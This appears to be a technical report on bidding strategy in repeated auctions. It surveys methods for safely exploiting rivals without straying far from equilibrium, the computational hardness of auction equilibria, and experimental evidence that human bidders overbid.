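A bidder can use the record of its rivals' behavior to depart from equilibrium while limiting how much it would lose if it were wrong about them. Most work on this idea concerns two-player zero-sum games such as poker, where that loss can be defined exactly. An equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game, and the exposure of any other strategy is how far its average payoff falls below that value against the worst possible opponent. In 2004 McCracken and Bowling proposed that a player limit its exposure and choose the strategy within that limit that earns most against its opponent model. Their method was too slow for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors.

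### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a way to do the same thing in large games. They imagine a player who has studied an old version of a rival program and suspects that its designer has since improved it. The player assumes that the rival follows the old model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as it can. The procedure has four steps:

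1. Build a model of the rival from past play.
2. Choose p, between 0 and 1.
3. Write down a modified game that opens with a random draw, which only the rival sees. With probability p the rival must follow the model, and otherwise it may play anything.
4. Solve the modified game for its equilibrium and play one's own side of it.

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the modified game as two copies of the original joined by a chance event, where the player cannot tell which copy it is in. The result is the ordinary equilibrium when p is 0 and the best response to the model when p is 1.

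Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and a rival seems to play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to play paper every time, but a rival who notices will play scissors. Solving the modified game for every value of p gives three strategies in total.

| p | Strategy | Average gain if the model is right | Exposure |
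|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move equally often | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle strategy keeps two-thirds of the gain with one-third of the exposure. Tossing a weighted coin between the equilibrium and always playing paper gains only 0.08 at the same exposure of 0.33. Johanson and colleagues prove that, in general, for any p above 0, the resulting strategy earns at least as much against the model as any other strategy with the same exposure or less.

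They tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They typically watched a program play 5 million hands to build a model of it, then computed a best response and a restricted response with an exposure of about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. In the same unit, a player who folds every hand loses 750. Four of the seven opponents show the pattern.

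| Opponent | Won by a near-equilibrium program | Won by the best response to this opponent | Won by the restricted response to this opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 |

The best responses did badly against opponents they were not built for. They averaged between −148 and 3 per hand against all seven programs and the near-equilibrium one, while the restricted responses averaged between 43 and 78 and the near-equilibrium program averaged 56. The restricted responses' averages overstate how well they do against other opponents, because each includes the opponent that the response was built to beat. The response to A60 averages 78, but without A60 it averages about 7, while the near-equilibrium program wins about 51 from the same opponents. Limiting exposure greatly reduced the harm from a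 wrong model, but the harm was still considerable.

In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) choose p from the evidence. Their program starts at the equilibrium and records how often the opponent takes each action. It counts a deviation only when the confidence interval for an action's frequency lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency, and then models the smallest departure from equilibrium that fits the data. It solves for a restricted response to that model and computes the exposure of the exact strategy it is about to play. If the exposure exceeds a set limit, the program falls back to a lower p. A mistaken model can therefore reduce the gain but cannot push exposure past the limit.

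Against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, this program gained 6.2 times as much as a rule that waited for enough evidence to justify full exploitation. Choosing between strategies by coin toss, with the same estimates, led to an exposure 13.6 times the budget. In a larger version of Leduc, the program often failed to confirm any habit in its opponents' play during short matches. A supplier that bids against its rivals only a few times a year would have the same difficulty.

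### Risking only what rivals have given away

A player with an exposure of 0.1 can lose 0.1 per round on average for as long as it keeps the same strategy. Ganzfried and Sandholm published a method in 2015 that removes this cost. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain that it depends on "gifts", which are mistakes that would cost the opponent something even against an equilibrium player. The player keeps an account of them:

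1. Start the account, k, at zero.
2. In each round, choose the strategy that earns most against the opponent model from those with an exposure of at most k.
3. After the round, work out what this strategy earns on average against the move the opponent actually made. Subtract the value of the game and add the result, which may be negative, to k.

Because the player never risks more than k, the account never falls below zero, so total expected winnings never fall below what the equilibrium guarantees. An opponent who plays badly for ten rounds to lure the player into a trap can win back only what it gave away. The account uses average winnings because the player can win by luck even when the opponent makes no mistake. If the opponent has hidden cards, the player assumes that the opponent would have played perfectly in every situation that did not come up.

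In some games, a rival cannot give the player gifts. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a rival who always plays rock breaks even against the equilibrium mix, so the account stays at zero and the player can never exploit the rival. Suppose the rules also let the rival concede a round and lose 0.3. After one concession, the player can risk 0.3 in the next round and earn 0.15 on average against the rock-heavy rival described above. If the rival has anticipated this and plays scissors, the player loses the 0.3 on average and goes back to the equilibrium.

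The original method needs an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for the largest poker games. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the player's starting strategy. They tested this over 40,000 matches of 1,000 hands in enlarged versions of Kuhn poker, a game in which each player holds one card. The table shows the first player's average winnings per hand, in pounds, in the version with four bet sizes, starting from a near-exact equilibrium. The first player is at a disadvantage in this game, so the equilibrium guarantees only −0.056.

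| Opponent | Fixed equilibrium strategy | Risking accumulated gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | 0.239 | 0.583 |
| Plays close to equilibrium, with errors | −0.027 | −0.010 |
| Random for 100 hands, then best-responds | −0.018 | 0.002 |
| Plays the equilibrium | −0.056 | −0.056 |

The method never did worse than the fixed strategy in these tests, but most of the gain came from an opponent that played at random. In the version with six cards, the gain against the opponent with small errors was only 0.002. Saving the gifts for the last hands earned less than the fixed strategy against the opponent that changed its play.

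### No-regret learning

Both methods above start from an equilibrium and an opponent model. No-regret learning needs neither. Let u_t(b) be the profit that bid b would have earned in round t against the bids that rivals actually made, and let b_t be the bid the bidder chose. After T rounds, its regret is

R(T) = max over b of [u_1(b) + … + u_T(b)] − [u_1(b_1) + … + u_T(b_T)]

A bidder has no regret if R(T)/T shrinks towards zero whatever the rivals do. When the bidder's value changes from round to round, b should be a rule, such as "bid half of value", rather than an amount.

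Multiplicative weights is a simple algorithm with this property:

1. List K candidate bids or rules and give each a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, multiply every candidate's weight by e^(η × profit), where the profit is what that candidate would have earned and η is a small positive number.

Suppose a bidder with value 0.8 sets η to 0.3 and considers bids of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.55 against the round-number rival, who bids 0.25 or 0.50. If the rival bids 0.50 in the first round, the three bids would have earned 0, 0 and 0.25, so the chance of choosing 0.55 next rises from 33% to 35%. After 100 rounds in which the rival makes each bid half the time, 0.30 and 0.55 would each have earned 25 in total and 0.40 would have earned 20. The bidder now chooses 0.40 only 10% of the time.

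If profits lie between 0 and 1 and η is √(8 ln K / T), the expected regret is at most √(T ln K / 2). With 11 candidate rules, which bid 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100% of value, the bound is about 11 over 100 rounds and 110 over 10,000 rounds. One of the rules is the two-bidder equilibrium, which bids half of value. Over 10,000 rounds, the bidder's expected profit is therefore at most 0.011 per round below what the equilibrium rule would have earned against the same rival bids. The same bound holds against whichever of the 11 rules would have done best. Over 100 rounds the shortfall could be 0.11 per round, which is most of the 0.167 that the equilibrium earns, so the guarantee is of little use to a bidder with a short record.

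The bidder also has to know what each candidate would have earned, which usually requires seeing the highest rival bid. Versions that use only the bidder's own results learn more slowly.

The guarantee compares the bidder only with fixed rules. If a rival changes its habits halfway through, every fixed rule may do poorly, so a bidder can have little regret and still earn little profit. The guarantee also treats rivals' bids as fixed. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, point out that this misses rivals who respond to past play. In Vergote's example, two bidders who take turns by coin toss average 1/4 each. Bidding just above zero in every round would have beaten all the rival's recorded bids and averaged 1/2, so the regret is 1/4 per round. But the rival would have retaliated after the first such bid, cutting the profit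 to 1/6. Liu and colleagues propose a measure of regret that accounts for rivals' reactions.

A rival who recognises a no-regret learner may also be able to steer it. Collina and Schneider, in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Repeated Games*, use repeated advertising auctions as their example and treat resistance to manipulation as a requirement separate from no regret.

### Adapting without rewarding a bully

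A player can be hard to exploit in a single round and still give its rivals a reason to behave badly. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022) illustrate this with the game of Chicken in *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*. Each player either yields or insists. If both yield, each gets 0.5. If one insists, it gets 1 and the other gets 0.25. If both insist, neither gets anything. Yielding is the best response to a rival who always insists, so a player known to best-respond invites its rivals to insist. If the two players took turns insisting, each would average 0.625.

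DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm, LAFF, starts by trying to learn a best response to the rival while checking its own average earnings. If these fall too far below the fair level (0.625 in Chicken), it switches to the fair arrangement and punishes any departure from it. Against a rival who simply adapts, it holds out for more than half and gets it. If nothing else works, it plays the strategy that guarantees the safety value. DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that LAFF's average regret shrinks to zero against several classes of opponent, though the target used to measure regret differs for each class. They also prove that rivals cannot profit in the long run by bullying it.

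LAFF and seven other algorithms played each other in 11 two-player games of up to 200,000 rounds. When each algorithm faced the opponent that did best against it, LAFF averaged 0.77 as first player, second to the 0.91 of Bully, an algorithm that always insists on its preferred outcome. However, two Bullies earned only 0.48 and 0.44 against each other, while two copies of LAFF earned 0.77 and 0.74. In three of the games, LAFF's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, which the paper attributes partly to the difficulty of tuning LAFF's tests.

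LAFF requires knowing both players' payoffs, but a bidder does not know its rivals' values. The fair arrangement between two bidders would also resemble taking turns winning at a low price, which competition law generally forbids bidders to agree on.

### Limits that work in an auction

In a first-price auction, a limit based on the safety value barely constrains a bidder, since that value is zero and every bid up to the bidder's own value meets it. The bidder can therefore still choose the full best response to a doubtful model of the opponent. More generally, Damer and Gini point out that if the opponent has a punishing move that hurts the player whatever the player does, the safe strategies include the best response to the prediction at every level of risk.

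Their replacement, Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety, has two settings, w and r. The player assumes that the opponent follows the prediction with probability w and otherwise best-responds to the player's strategy, as if it had seen that strategy in advance. Among strategies whose worst case is within r of the safety value, the player picks the one that earns most under this assumption. In a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors where both players can gain from some outcomes, the best response to a predicted rock earns 1.5 if the prediction is right and −0.5 against a best-responding opponent. For w below 0.6, the method instead picks a mix that earns 0.7 in both cases.

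Damer and Gini tested several methods for 100 rounds each. Their own method took 10 to 20 rounds to recognise a best-responding opponent, and then earned more than a restricted Nash response with the same w. It did less well against an opponent that changed its play after 50 rounds, because the earlier successes had raised its allowance for risk and its confidence in the prediction.

In an auction, r has no effect on bids up to the bidder's value, but w still does. In a simpler version, the round-number rival follows its record with probability w and otherwise plays the uniform equilibrium. For a bidder with value 0.8, the best bid stays slightly below 0.40 until w reaches about 18%, then jumps to just above 0.50. The higher bid earns 0.30 whether or not the rival follows its record, while the equilibrium bid of 0.40 earns 0.20 if the rival follows it and 0.32 if not. The bidder should therefore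 exploit this rival even if it thinks the record is probably out of date, as long as w is above about 18%.

A bidder can also set a floor that does restrict its bids if it assumes, as Tennenholtz does, that rivals never bid above their own values. With one rival and uniform values, a bid b then guarantees an expected profit of (0.8 − b) × b, which is highest, at 0.16, for the equilibrium bid of 0.40. A bidder willing to give up at most 0.015 of that can bid anything from about 0.28 to 0.52. This rules out a bid just above 0.25 but allows one just above 0.50, the best response to the round-number rival. The floor fails if a rival is willing to bid above its own value to punish the bidder.

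When there are several rivals, *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) suggests giving each rival its own model and its own probability of following that model, and assuming that the rival otherwise best-responds. In principle, this extends restricted Nash response to auctions, but the bidder has to solve for an equilibrium among all the rivals.

Bidders must also learn from incomplete records, since many sellers publish only the winning bid. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) studies a similar problem in zero-sum games where a player sees only part of its opponent's hidden information. The player may experiment to learn more, but every experiment must meet the same worst-case floor as ordinary play. A bidder could apply this rule to experimental bids by using a floor like the one above. A floor of zero would be too weak, because it would allow any experimental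 bid up to the bidder's full value for the item.

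## Whether the equilibrium can be computed

The designers of ATTac-2001 dismissed the equilibrium as intractable, and Jiang and Leyton-Brown recommend modelling opponents when nobody can compute it. "Intractable" can mean that the equilibrium has no formula, that no efficient algorithm works for every auction of its type, or that nobody has solved the auction in question. A missing formula matters little, because a computer can often find the bids without one. Complexity theorists ask whether one efficient algorithm can handle every auction of a type, including the hardest, but a bidder only needs to solve its own auction.

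### Complexity classes

In complexity theory, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can efficiently check the evidence for a "yes". The NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, since an efficient algorithm for any of them would give one for every question in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as the NP-complete questions.

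When theory guarantees that an equilibrium exists, the remaining task is to find one. PPAD is a class of such search problems, in which a path of steps leads to a solution but may be too long to follow. PPAD-complete problems are as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. FIXP is the corresponding class for exact solutions, which can involve irrational numbers that a computer cannot write out in full.

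Researchers therefore mostly look for an ε-equilibrium, in which no bidder can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies. This is usually good enough for a bidder, though the bids may differ noticeably from those in an exact equilibrium. If both bidders in the uniform auction bid 44% of their value instead of the equilibrium 50%, neither can gain more than 0.007 by switching.

### First-price auctions of a single item

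Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved the first hardness results in 2021. In their model, values are continuous, bids come from a finite list, and priors are subjective, so two bidders may hold different beliefs about a third. Finding an ε-equilibrium in this model is PPAD-complete, even for some fixed ε, and finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete. The proof needs many bidders, but only a few possible bids and very simple distributions.

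Proofs of this kind build an auction that works like an electronic circuit. Each wire corresponds to a bidder, and how readily that bidder bids high represents a number between 0 and 1. The proofs choose values and beliefs so that, for example, a third bidder's best response is to bid high about as often as the first two combined. Finding an equilibrium therefore means finding numbers that fit the whole circuit, which is a PPAD-complete problem. Subjective priors make it easy to connect the bidders this way, because the third bidder can believe that every opponent except the first two has a value of zero.

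Real bidders are unlikely to hold such beliefs, so later work tried to do without them. Chen and Peng (2023), in *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules*, assumed common priors and independent values. Every bidder then faces almost the same rivals, which makes it hard to encode a circuit in the auction for a hardness proof. Chen and Peng overcame this with an unusual tie-breaking rule, which can favour different bidders depending on which two or three of them are tied. Under that rule, finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete if ε has to shrink as the number of bidders grows. If ties are settled by a fair draw, as auction theory normally assumes, they have an algorithm whose running time grows with the fourth power of the number of bidders, though it may slow down drastically as ε gets smaller.

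If values also come from a finite list, a pure equilibrium, in which each value leads to one bid, may not exist, even with two bidders and identical priors. Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions*, prove that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete with subjective priors. A mixed equilibrium, in which bidders may randomise, always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete.

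When bidders' values are correlated, equilibria can be hard to compute even without subjective priors or unusual tie-breaking rules. In this setting, all the values come from one joint distribution that everybody knows, as with the two builders who share a steel supplier. *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is still NP-hard. *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding a mixed ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete for some fixed ε, even if the only possible bids are 0, 1/5 and 2/5.

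None of these proofs covers the textbook auction, in which values are independent, everybody knows the distributions and a fair draw settles ties. As of October 2026, Chen and colleagues say that the complexity of this case "remains wide open". ATTac-2001's designers may well have been right about their 28 interlocking auctions, but no theorem supports the same conclusion for a single textbook first-price auction.

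### Where efficient algorithms exist

If n bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution F and can bid any amount, the equilibrium has a formula:

bid = v − [∫₀ᵛ F(x)^(n − 1) dx] / F(v)^(n − 1)

For uniform values this gives a bid of (n − 1)v/n. It also gives the bid of 0.35 in the earlier example with values clustered near 0 and near 1.

Real bids come in steps of a cent or a dollar, and the formula is then no longer exact. Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions*, found the first efficient algorithm for this case. Bidders with higher values never bid less, so a bidding rule is just a list of the values at which the bid jumps. The following simplified version is for two bidders with uniform values who may bid only 0, 0.2 or 0.4:

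1. Guess U, the expected profit of a bidder with the highest possible value, 1, who bids 0.4.
2. From U, work out how often the rival must also bid 0.4. This gives the value at which the bid jumps from 0.2 to 0.4.
3. A bidder at that jump must do equally well with either bid, which gives the value at which the bid jumps from 0 to 0.2.
4. Apply the same condition once more to find where bids of 0 begin. They should begin at a value of 0. If the answer is higher, lower U, and if it is negative, raise U.

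| Guess for U | Jump from 0.2 to 0.4 | Jump from 0 to 0.2 | Where bids of 0 begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.600 | 0.200 | −0.200 |
| 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.286 | 0.000 |
| 0.52 | 0.733 | 0.350 | 0.114 |

The guess of 0.50 is right. A bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.4, as with continuous bids, and a bidder with value 0.5 bids 0.2 instead of 0.25. The full algorithm also handles bids that nobody uses, and its running time grows only modestly with each extra digit of accuracy.

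When all bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution F, a bidder that knows F can compute the equilibrium. It has to estimate F from past auctions, which is likely to limit it more than computing power does. Any computational hardness in independent private-value auctions must come from differences between the bidders. Even with such differences, the 2021 paper by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues gives an efficient algorithm when the numbers of bidders and possible bids are fixed.

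### Numerical solvers

When bidders differ from one another or want several items, computing an equilibrium usually requires a numerical solver, which may fail on some auctions. Many solvers, like Reeves and Wellman's, repeatedly compute best responses to the current bidding rules. If the rules stop changing, they are an equilibrium. A variant called fictitious play responds to the average of all earlier rules. *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria* (2026) applies it to first-price auctions with correlated values.

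To save time, solvers often search only simple bidding rules, such as fixed shares of value. Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018), in *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*, warn that this can produce "false precision". In their extreme example, a solver that allows only bids of zero immediately reports a perfect equilibrium, because no bidder has another bid to switch to. Their program searches quickly among restricted rules and then checks the result against every possible bid, which gives a proven upper limit on ε if values are independent. They used it on combinatorial auctions, where bidders can bid on packages of items. In their largest case, with six bidders and eight items, it found accurate equilibria under first-price rules and one other payment rule.

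Heidekrüger (2023), in *Learning Continuous and Pure Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, represents each bidder's rule as a neural network that turns a value into a bid. Training such a network normally requires knowing how profit changes with a slightly different bid. But in any single auction, a slightly higher bid usually doesn't change who wins, and when it does, profit jumps. Heidekrüger's method therefore makes small random changes to the networks and compares average profits over many simulated auctions. He tested it on every auction he could find whose equilibrium has a known formula, and it recovered an equilibrium each time. His largest case was a combinatorial auction with seven bidders and six items. For symmetric bidders, he proves that the method comes close to a local equilibrium, where no bidder can gain by changing their rule slightly. He has no such proof for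 asymmetric bidders, although the method worked for them too.

These successes are compatible with the hardness theorems, which show that, on standard assumptions, no algorithm can efficiently solve every auction of a given type. Heidekrüger suggests that common auction formats have extra structure that makes them tractable in practice. A road contractor with four known rivals, for example, does not face the circuit-like auctions constructed in the proofs. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that numerical methods scale poorly as bidders and items are added, and a market with seven bidders and six items is small.

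### Several items at once

Finding an equilibrium is harder when a seller runs a separate auction for each item at the same time and some bidders care about combinations of items. Cai and Papadimitriou, in *Simultaneous Bayesian Auctions and Computational Complexity*, prove that finding an equilibrium is PP-hard when these auctions are second-price. PP is a class of counting problems at least as hard as NP. A typical one asks whether more than half of all true-or-false assignments satisfy a logical formula.

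In one construction, each of n items has one rival bidder, who values it at 1 or 3 with equal probability. A bidder who values combinations does best to win every item whose price is low, so it ends up with a random subset of the n items. Whether it should also buy one additional item depends on how much value that item adds on average across all the subsets, of which there are more than a billion when n is 30.

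A bidder can estimate such an average by sampling, as ATTac-2001 did with hotel prices. The proof avoids this problem by making the decision depend on exponentially small differences in profit, which would not matter to a real bidder. But Cai and Papadimitriou also prove, with another construction, that finding and recognising an ε-equilibrium are both NP-hard for some constant ε. They call the assumption that rational bidders will reach such an equilibrium "quite problematic". Their result also weakens the argument that bidders who keep revising their bids end up at an equilibrium, because if they always did so quickly, a computer could solve the hard problem by simulating them.

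Budgets that span many auctions also make equilibria hard to find, because a second-price bidder with limited total spending can no longer simply bid its value for every item. Shimizu (2026), in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions*, proves that exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete in three models of automated bidding with financial limits. In one of them, advertisers have fixed bids and choose only how often to take part, and the result holds even when no item attracts more than three positive bids. First-price auctions are easier in a similar setting. Shimizu notes that when advertisers scale all their values by a single factor to stay within budget, the equilibrium factors are unique and an efficient algorithm finds them. That model leaves out shading for profit, so it does not help with the problem in the rest of this report.

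### Auctions in sequence

A bidder who replays the one-round equilibrium needs to solve only one round. But if winning one item changes what the next is worth, the rounds have to be solved together as a single game.

For first-price auctions held one after another, *Sequential Auctions and Externalities* (2011) proves that a pure equilibrium exists if bidders know one another's values, by solving the last auction first and working backwards. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* (2023) explains why this method fails when values are private. Every possible first-round bid leads to a different second round, so there are infinitely many to solve. In each one, bidders infer values from the bids they have seen, and the correct inference depends on the first-round bidding strategies, so the last round can't be solved separately. The same paper still computes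 some of these equilibria. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) also trains simulated bidders against each other, but only for short series with a few items for sale.

Real problems can differ greatly from these. *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (Danassis, 2025) describes a market in which companies with two vehicles each compete for parcel jobs, which an auction house offers one at a time in reverse first-price auctions. Each job has a pickup city, a delivery city and a weight. Companies know the distribution that jobs come from but not how many there will be, and they see each other's bids after every round. They have limited time to bid, and more time at the end to plan their routes.

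A company's cost for a new job is the cost of its best delivery plan with the job minus the cost of its best plan without it. Finding the best plan is NP-hard. A single vehicle with five jobs can make its ten stops in 113,400 different orders if each pickup comes before its delivery and capacity is not a limit. With ten jobs, there are about 2.4 quadrillion. Software can find good routes without trying them all, but the company can usually only estimate its own cost before the bidding deadline.

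The jobs also affect each other's costs. Suppose two companies each have a van in the same city, and a trip to another city costs 100. The auction house will sell two identical jobs for that trip, one after the other, and one van can carry both parcels. Whoever wins the first job can do the second at no extra cost, while the other company would have to spend 100, so the winner can take the second job for almost 100. Both companies should therefore be willing to do the first job for nothing, losing 100 on it to earn 100 on the next. If the second job turns up only half the time, they should bid no lower than 50. In the real market, a company would have to make this calculation for every job that might come up, on routes it cannot fully optimise, against rivals whose costs it can only guess from their bids. Danassis says the problem has no closed-form solution, and no solver described above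 comes close to solving it.

### Exploitation can be hard too

In a first-price auction for one item, a best response is easy to compute. Once a bidder has estimated its chance of winning with each possible bid, it only needs to calculate the expected profit from each and choose the bid with the highest. With bids in whole cents between $0 and $10, that takes about a thousand multiplications. The equilibrium may be much harder to find when rivals differ, so exploitation has a computational advantage here.

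The advantage mostly disappears in the delivery market. A company with a perfect model of its rivals' bids still needs to know its own cost, so it faces the same routing problem as a company looking for an equilibrium, and it also has to consider how each job would combine with future ones. The exploiter still avoids having to work out what every rival would do if they were all bidding optimally. For simultaneous auctions, Cai and Papadimitriou prove that finding one bidder's best response is PP-hard even when that bidder knows exactly how all the others bid.

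Planning several rounds ahead against a rival who learns is harder still. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, consider a player who knows both sides' payoffs and knows that its opponent uses multiplicative weights. Each of the player's moves changes the opponent's weights, so a move that loses money now may increase earnings later. Assos and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP (unless NP-complete problems have efficient algorithms), no efficient algorithm can always find a sequence of moves whose average earnings per round are within a certain fixed amount of the best possible. Their proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem in which all distances are 1 or 2 into a game where good sequences of moves correspond to short tours.

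*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this result to a wide class of learners who rarely choose moves that have done much worse than others so far. The problem remains hard even if the player can randomise, but it is easy in zero-sum games, where best-responding to the learner's current mix in every round earns almost as much as any plan could.

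A first-price auction is not zero-sum, but it has much more structure than an arbitrary game. Assos and colleagues mention an efficient algorithm for games in which each player has only two moves, and several for auctions and contracts. Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, describes earlier work showing that a seller who faces multiplicative-weights bidders can raise its revenue above that of the best one-round auction by adjusting only its minimum price. An exploiter can also avoid the planning problem by best-responding one round at a time, which is always easy to compute in a single-item auction but may not earn the maximum possible profit.

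## How far bidders stray from equilibrium in experiments

Exploiting rivals earns more than equilibrium bidding only if the rivals depart from the equilibrium in a way that changes the best bid. Such departures are hard to detect in real markets because outsiders rarely know what an item is worth to each bidder. In a laboratory auction, the experimenter assigns these values. For example, a subject who is told the item is worth 80 to them and wins with a bid of 60 receives the difference in cash. The experimenter can compare each bid with the equilibrium bid for the bidder's value.

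Economists have run first-price auctions like this one since about 1980, mostly with small groups who bid for many rounds and see the winning bid after each one. Subjects usually overbid, bidding more on average than the risk-neutral equilibrium, which is the equilibrium for bidders who care only about average profit.

### The size of the overbid

Pezanis-Christou and Wu (2018), in *A non-game-theoretic approach to bidding in first-price and all-pay auctions*, fitted bidding rules to data from several experiments. In the experiments by Katuščak, Michelucci and Zajíček, each subject took part in a single auction and wrote down a bid for each of six possible values, one of which counted. Filiz and Ozbay's experiment was similar, with ten possible values. In both cases, the best-fitting rule was to bid a fixed share of one's value. The table shows the shares that follow from the estimates. The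 ranges cover versions in which subjects expected to learn different things after the auction.

| Experiment | Bidders | Subjects | Equilibrium share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katuščak and colleagues | 2 | 216 | 50% | 68–69% |
| Katuščak and colleagues, one person against a computer playing the equilibrium | 2 | 216 | 50% | 69–71% |
| Katuščak and colleagues | 4 | 96 | 75% | 76–78% |
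| Katuščak and colleagues, repeating Filiz and Ozbay's design | 4 | 96 | 75% | 81% |
| Filiz and Ozbay | 4 | 96 | 75% | 77–88% |

Subjects overbid far more with one rival than with three. According to Pezanis-Christou and Wu, professional bidders in laboratory auctions, like students, used simple markup rules instead of maximising expected profit.

Overbidding on this scale benefits the seller at the bidders' expense. If two bidders both offer 70% of their value, each earns 0.10 per round on average, against 0.167 at the equilibrium. A bidder who knew that its rival bids 70% could raise its profit to 0.119 by bidding half its value, which is also the equilibrium bid.

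### Auctions without feedback

In *Varying the number of bidders in the first-price sealed-bid auction*, Füllbrunn and Neugebauer (2013) suspected that subjects overbid partly because they react to what they see between rounds. In their main experiment, 110 students bid in groups of 3 to 14 for 50 rounds and learned nothing about prices, rivals' bids or their own earnings until the end.

| Bidders | Equilibrium share | Average share bid | Average share bid on the top quarter of values |
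|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 80.0% | 80.9% | 80.5% |
| 7 | 85.7% | 82.7% | 86.0% |
| 9 | 88.9% | 83.2% | 87.0% |
| 14 | 92.9% | 84.2% | 88.9% |

Groups of three overbid as usual, but larger groups bid at or below the equilibrium. Much of the underbidding came from subjects with low values, who had almost no chance of winning and so had little reason to bid carefully. Among the top half of values, which decide most auctions, only bids in the groups of three differed significantly from the equilibrium. In a second experiment, 42 subjects each bid in four auctions at once, with 3, 7, 14 and 21 bidders, and the pattern was the same.

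Füllbrunn and Neugebauer then looked at ten groups, each with seven or ten subjects, who saw the winning bid after every round. In all ten groups, subjects with values in the top half bid above the equilibrium on average. In the groups of seven, bids on the top quarter of values exceeded the equilibrium by an average of about 7% of value, compared with 0.3% in the groups of seven that got no feedback. This evidence is thin, with only two groups of ten subjects, but repeated markets usually reveal the winning bid, so they resemble these ten groups more than the ones without feedback.

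Underbidding in the large groups would be worth exploiting. If all 13 rivals bid exactly 89% of their value, a bidder with value 1 could win for certain by bidding 0.89 instead of the equilibrium bid of 0.93. Over all values, the best response would earn about 11% more than the equilibrium bid. But this underbidding appeared when nobody saw any bids, so bidders in those auctions would have had no record to learn it from.

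### Explanations, and whether a rival could profit

Economists' oldest explanation is risk aversion. A subject who raises a bid from 40 to 50 accepts a smaller profit for a better chance of winning, which a cautious person may prefer. In the standard version, a profit of w is worth w^r to the bidder, with r below 1, and in equilibrium each of n such bidders bids a share (n − 1)/(n − 1 + r) of their value. With r = 0.45, two bidders would each bid 69%, which matches the table. However, four bidders with the same r would each bid 87%, and most of the four-bidder experiments found about 80% or less, so a single fixed level of risk aversion cannot explain both results.

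Another explanation is regret. A subject who values the item at 80 and loses to a bid of 55 has missed a profit, and one who wins with 55 when the next bid was 35 has overpaid. People who expect to regret both, and mind losing more, will bid above the equilibrium. For two bidders, Pezanis-Christou and Wu's estimates imply that subjects weighted regret at overpaying only about a fifth as heavily as regret at losing. The estimated weights are much closer to equal with four bidders, so this explanation also needs different weights for different group sizes.

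If regret affects bids, then what bidders expect to learn after the auction should affect them too. Filiz and Ozbay's subjects bid 88% of value when they knew that losers would see the winning bid, and 77–79% otherwise. When Katuščak and colleagues repeated the design with more subjects per version, subjects bid 81% of value with or without that information. Feedback has a clearer effect in repeated auctions. In two of the experiments that Pezanis-Christou and Wu analysed, one with pairs and one with groups of four, subjects bid more when they saw only the winning bid than when they saw all the bids.

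Learning can explain this without anticipated regret. Losers who see a winning bid below their value learn that they should have bid more, while winners who see only their own bid don't learn how much they could have saved. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer describe a test of this idea by Neugebauer and Selten, in which people bid against computers that bid at random. When subjects saw only the winning bid, they overbid on average at every group size from three to nine. When they also saw the highest rival bid, they overbid on average only in groups of four.

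With uniform values, risk aversion and regret in these simple forms both lead bidders to offer a fixed share of their value that is higher than the equilibrium share. Their rivals therefore cannot profit by departing from the equilibrium bid. Learning makes the share change from round to round, but a rival who could predict each change would still gain nothing as long as the share stayed above the equilibrium level.

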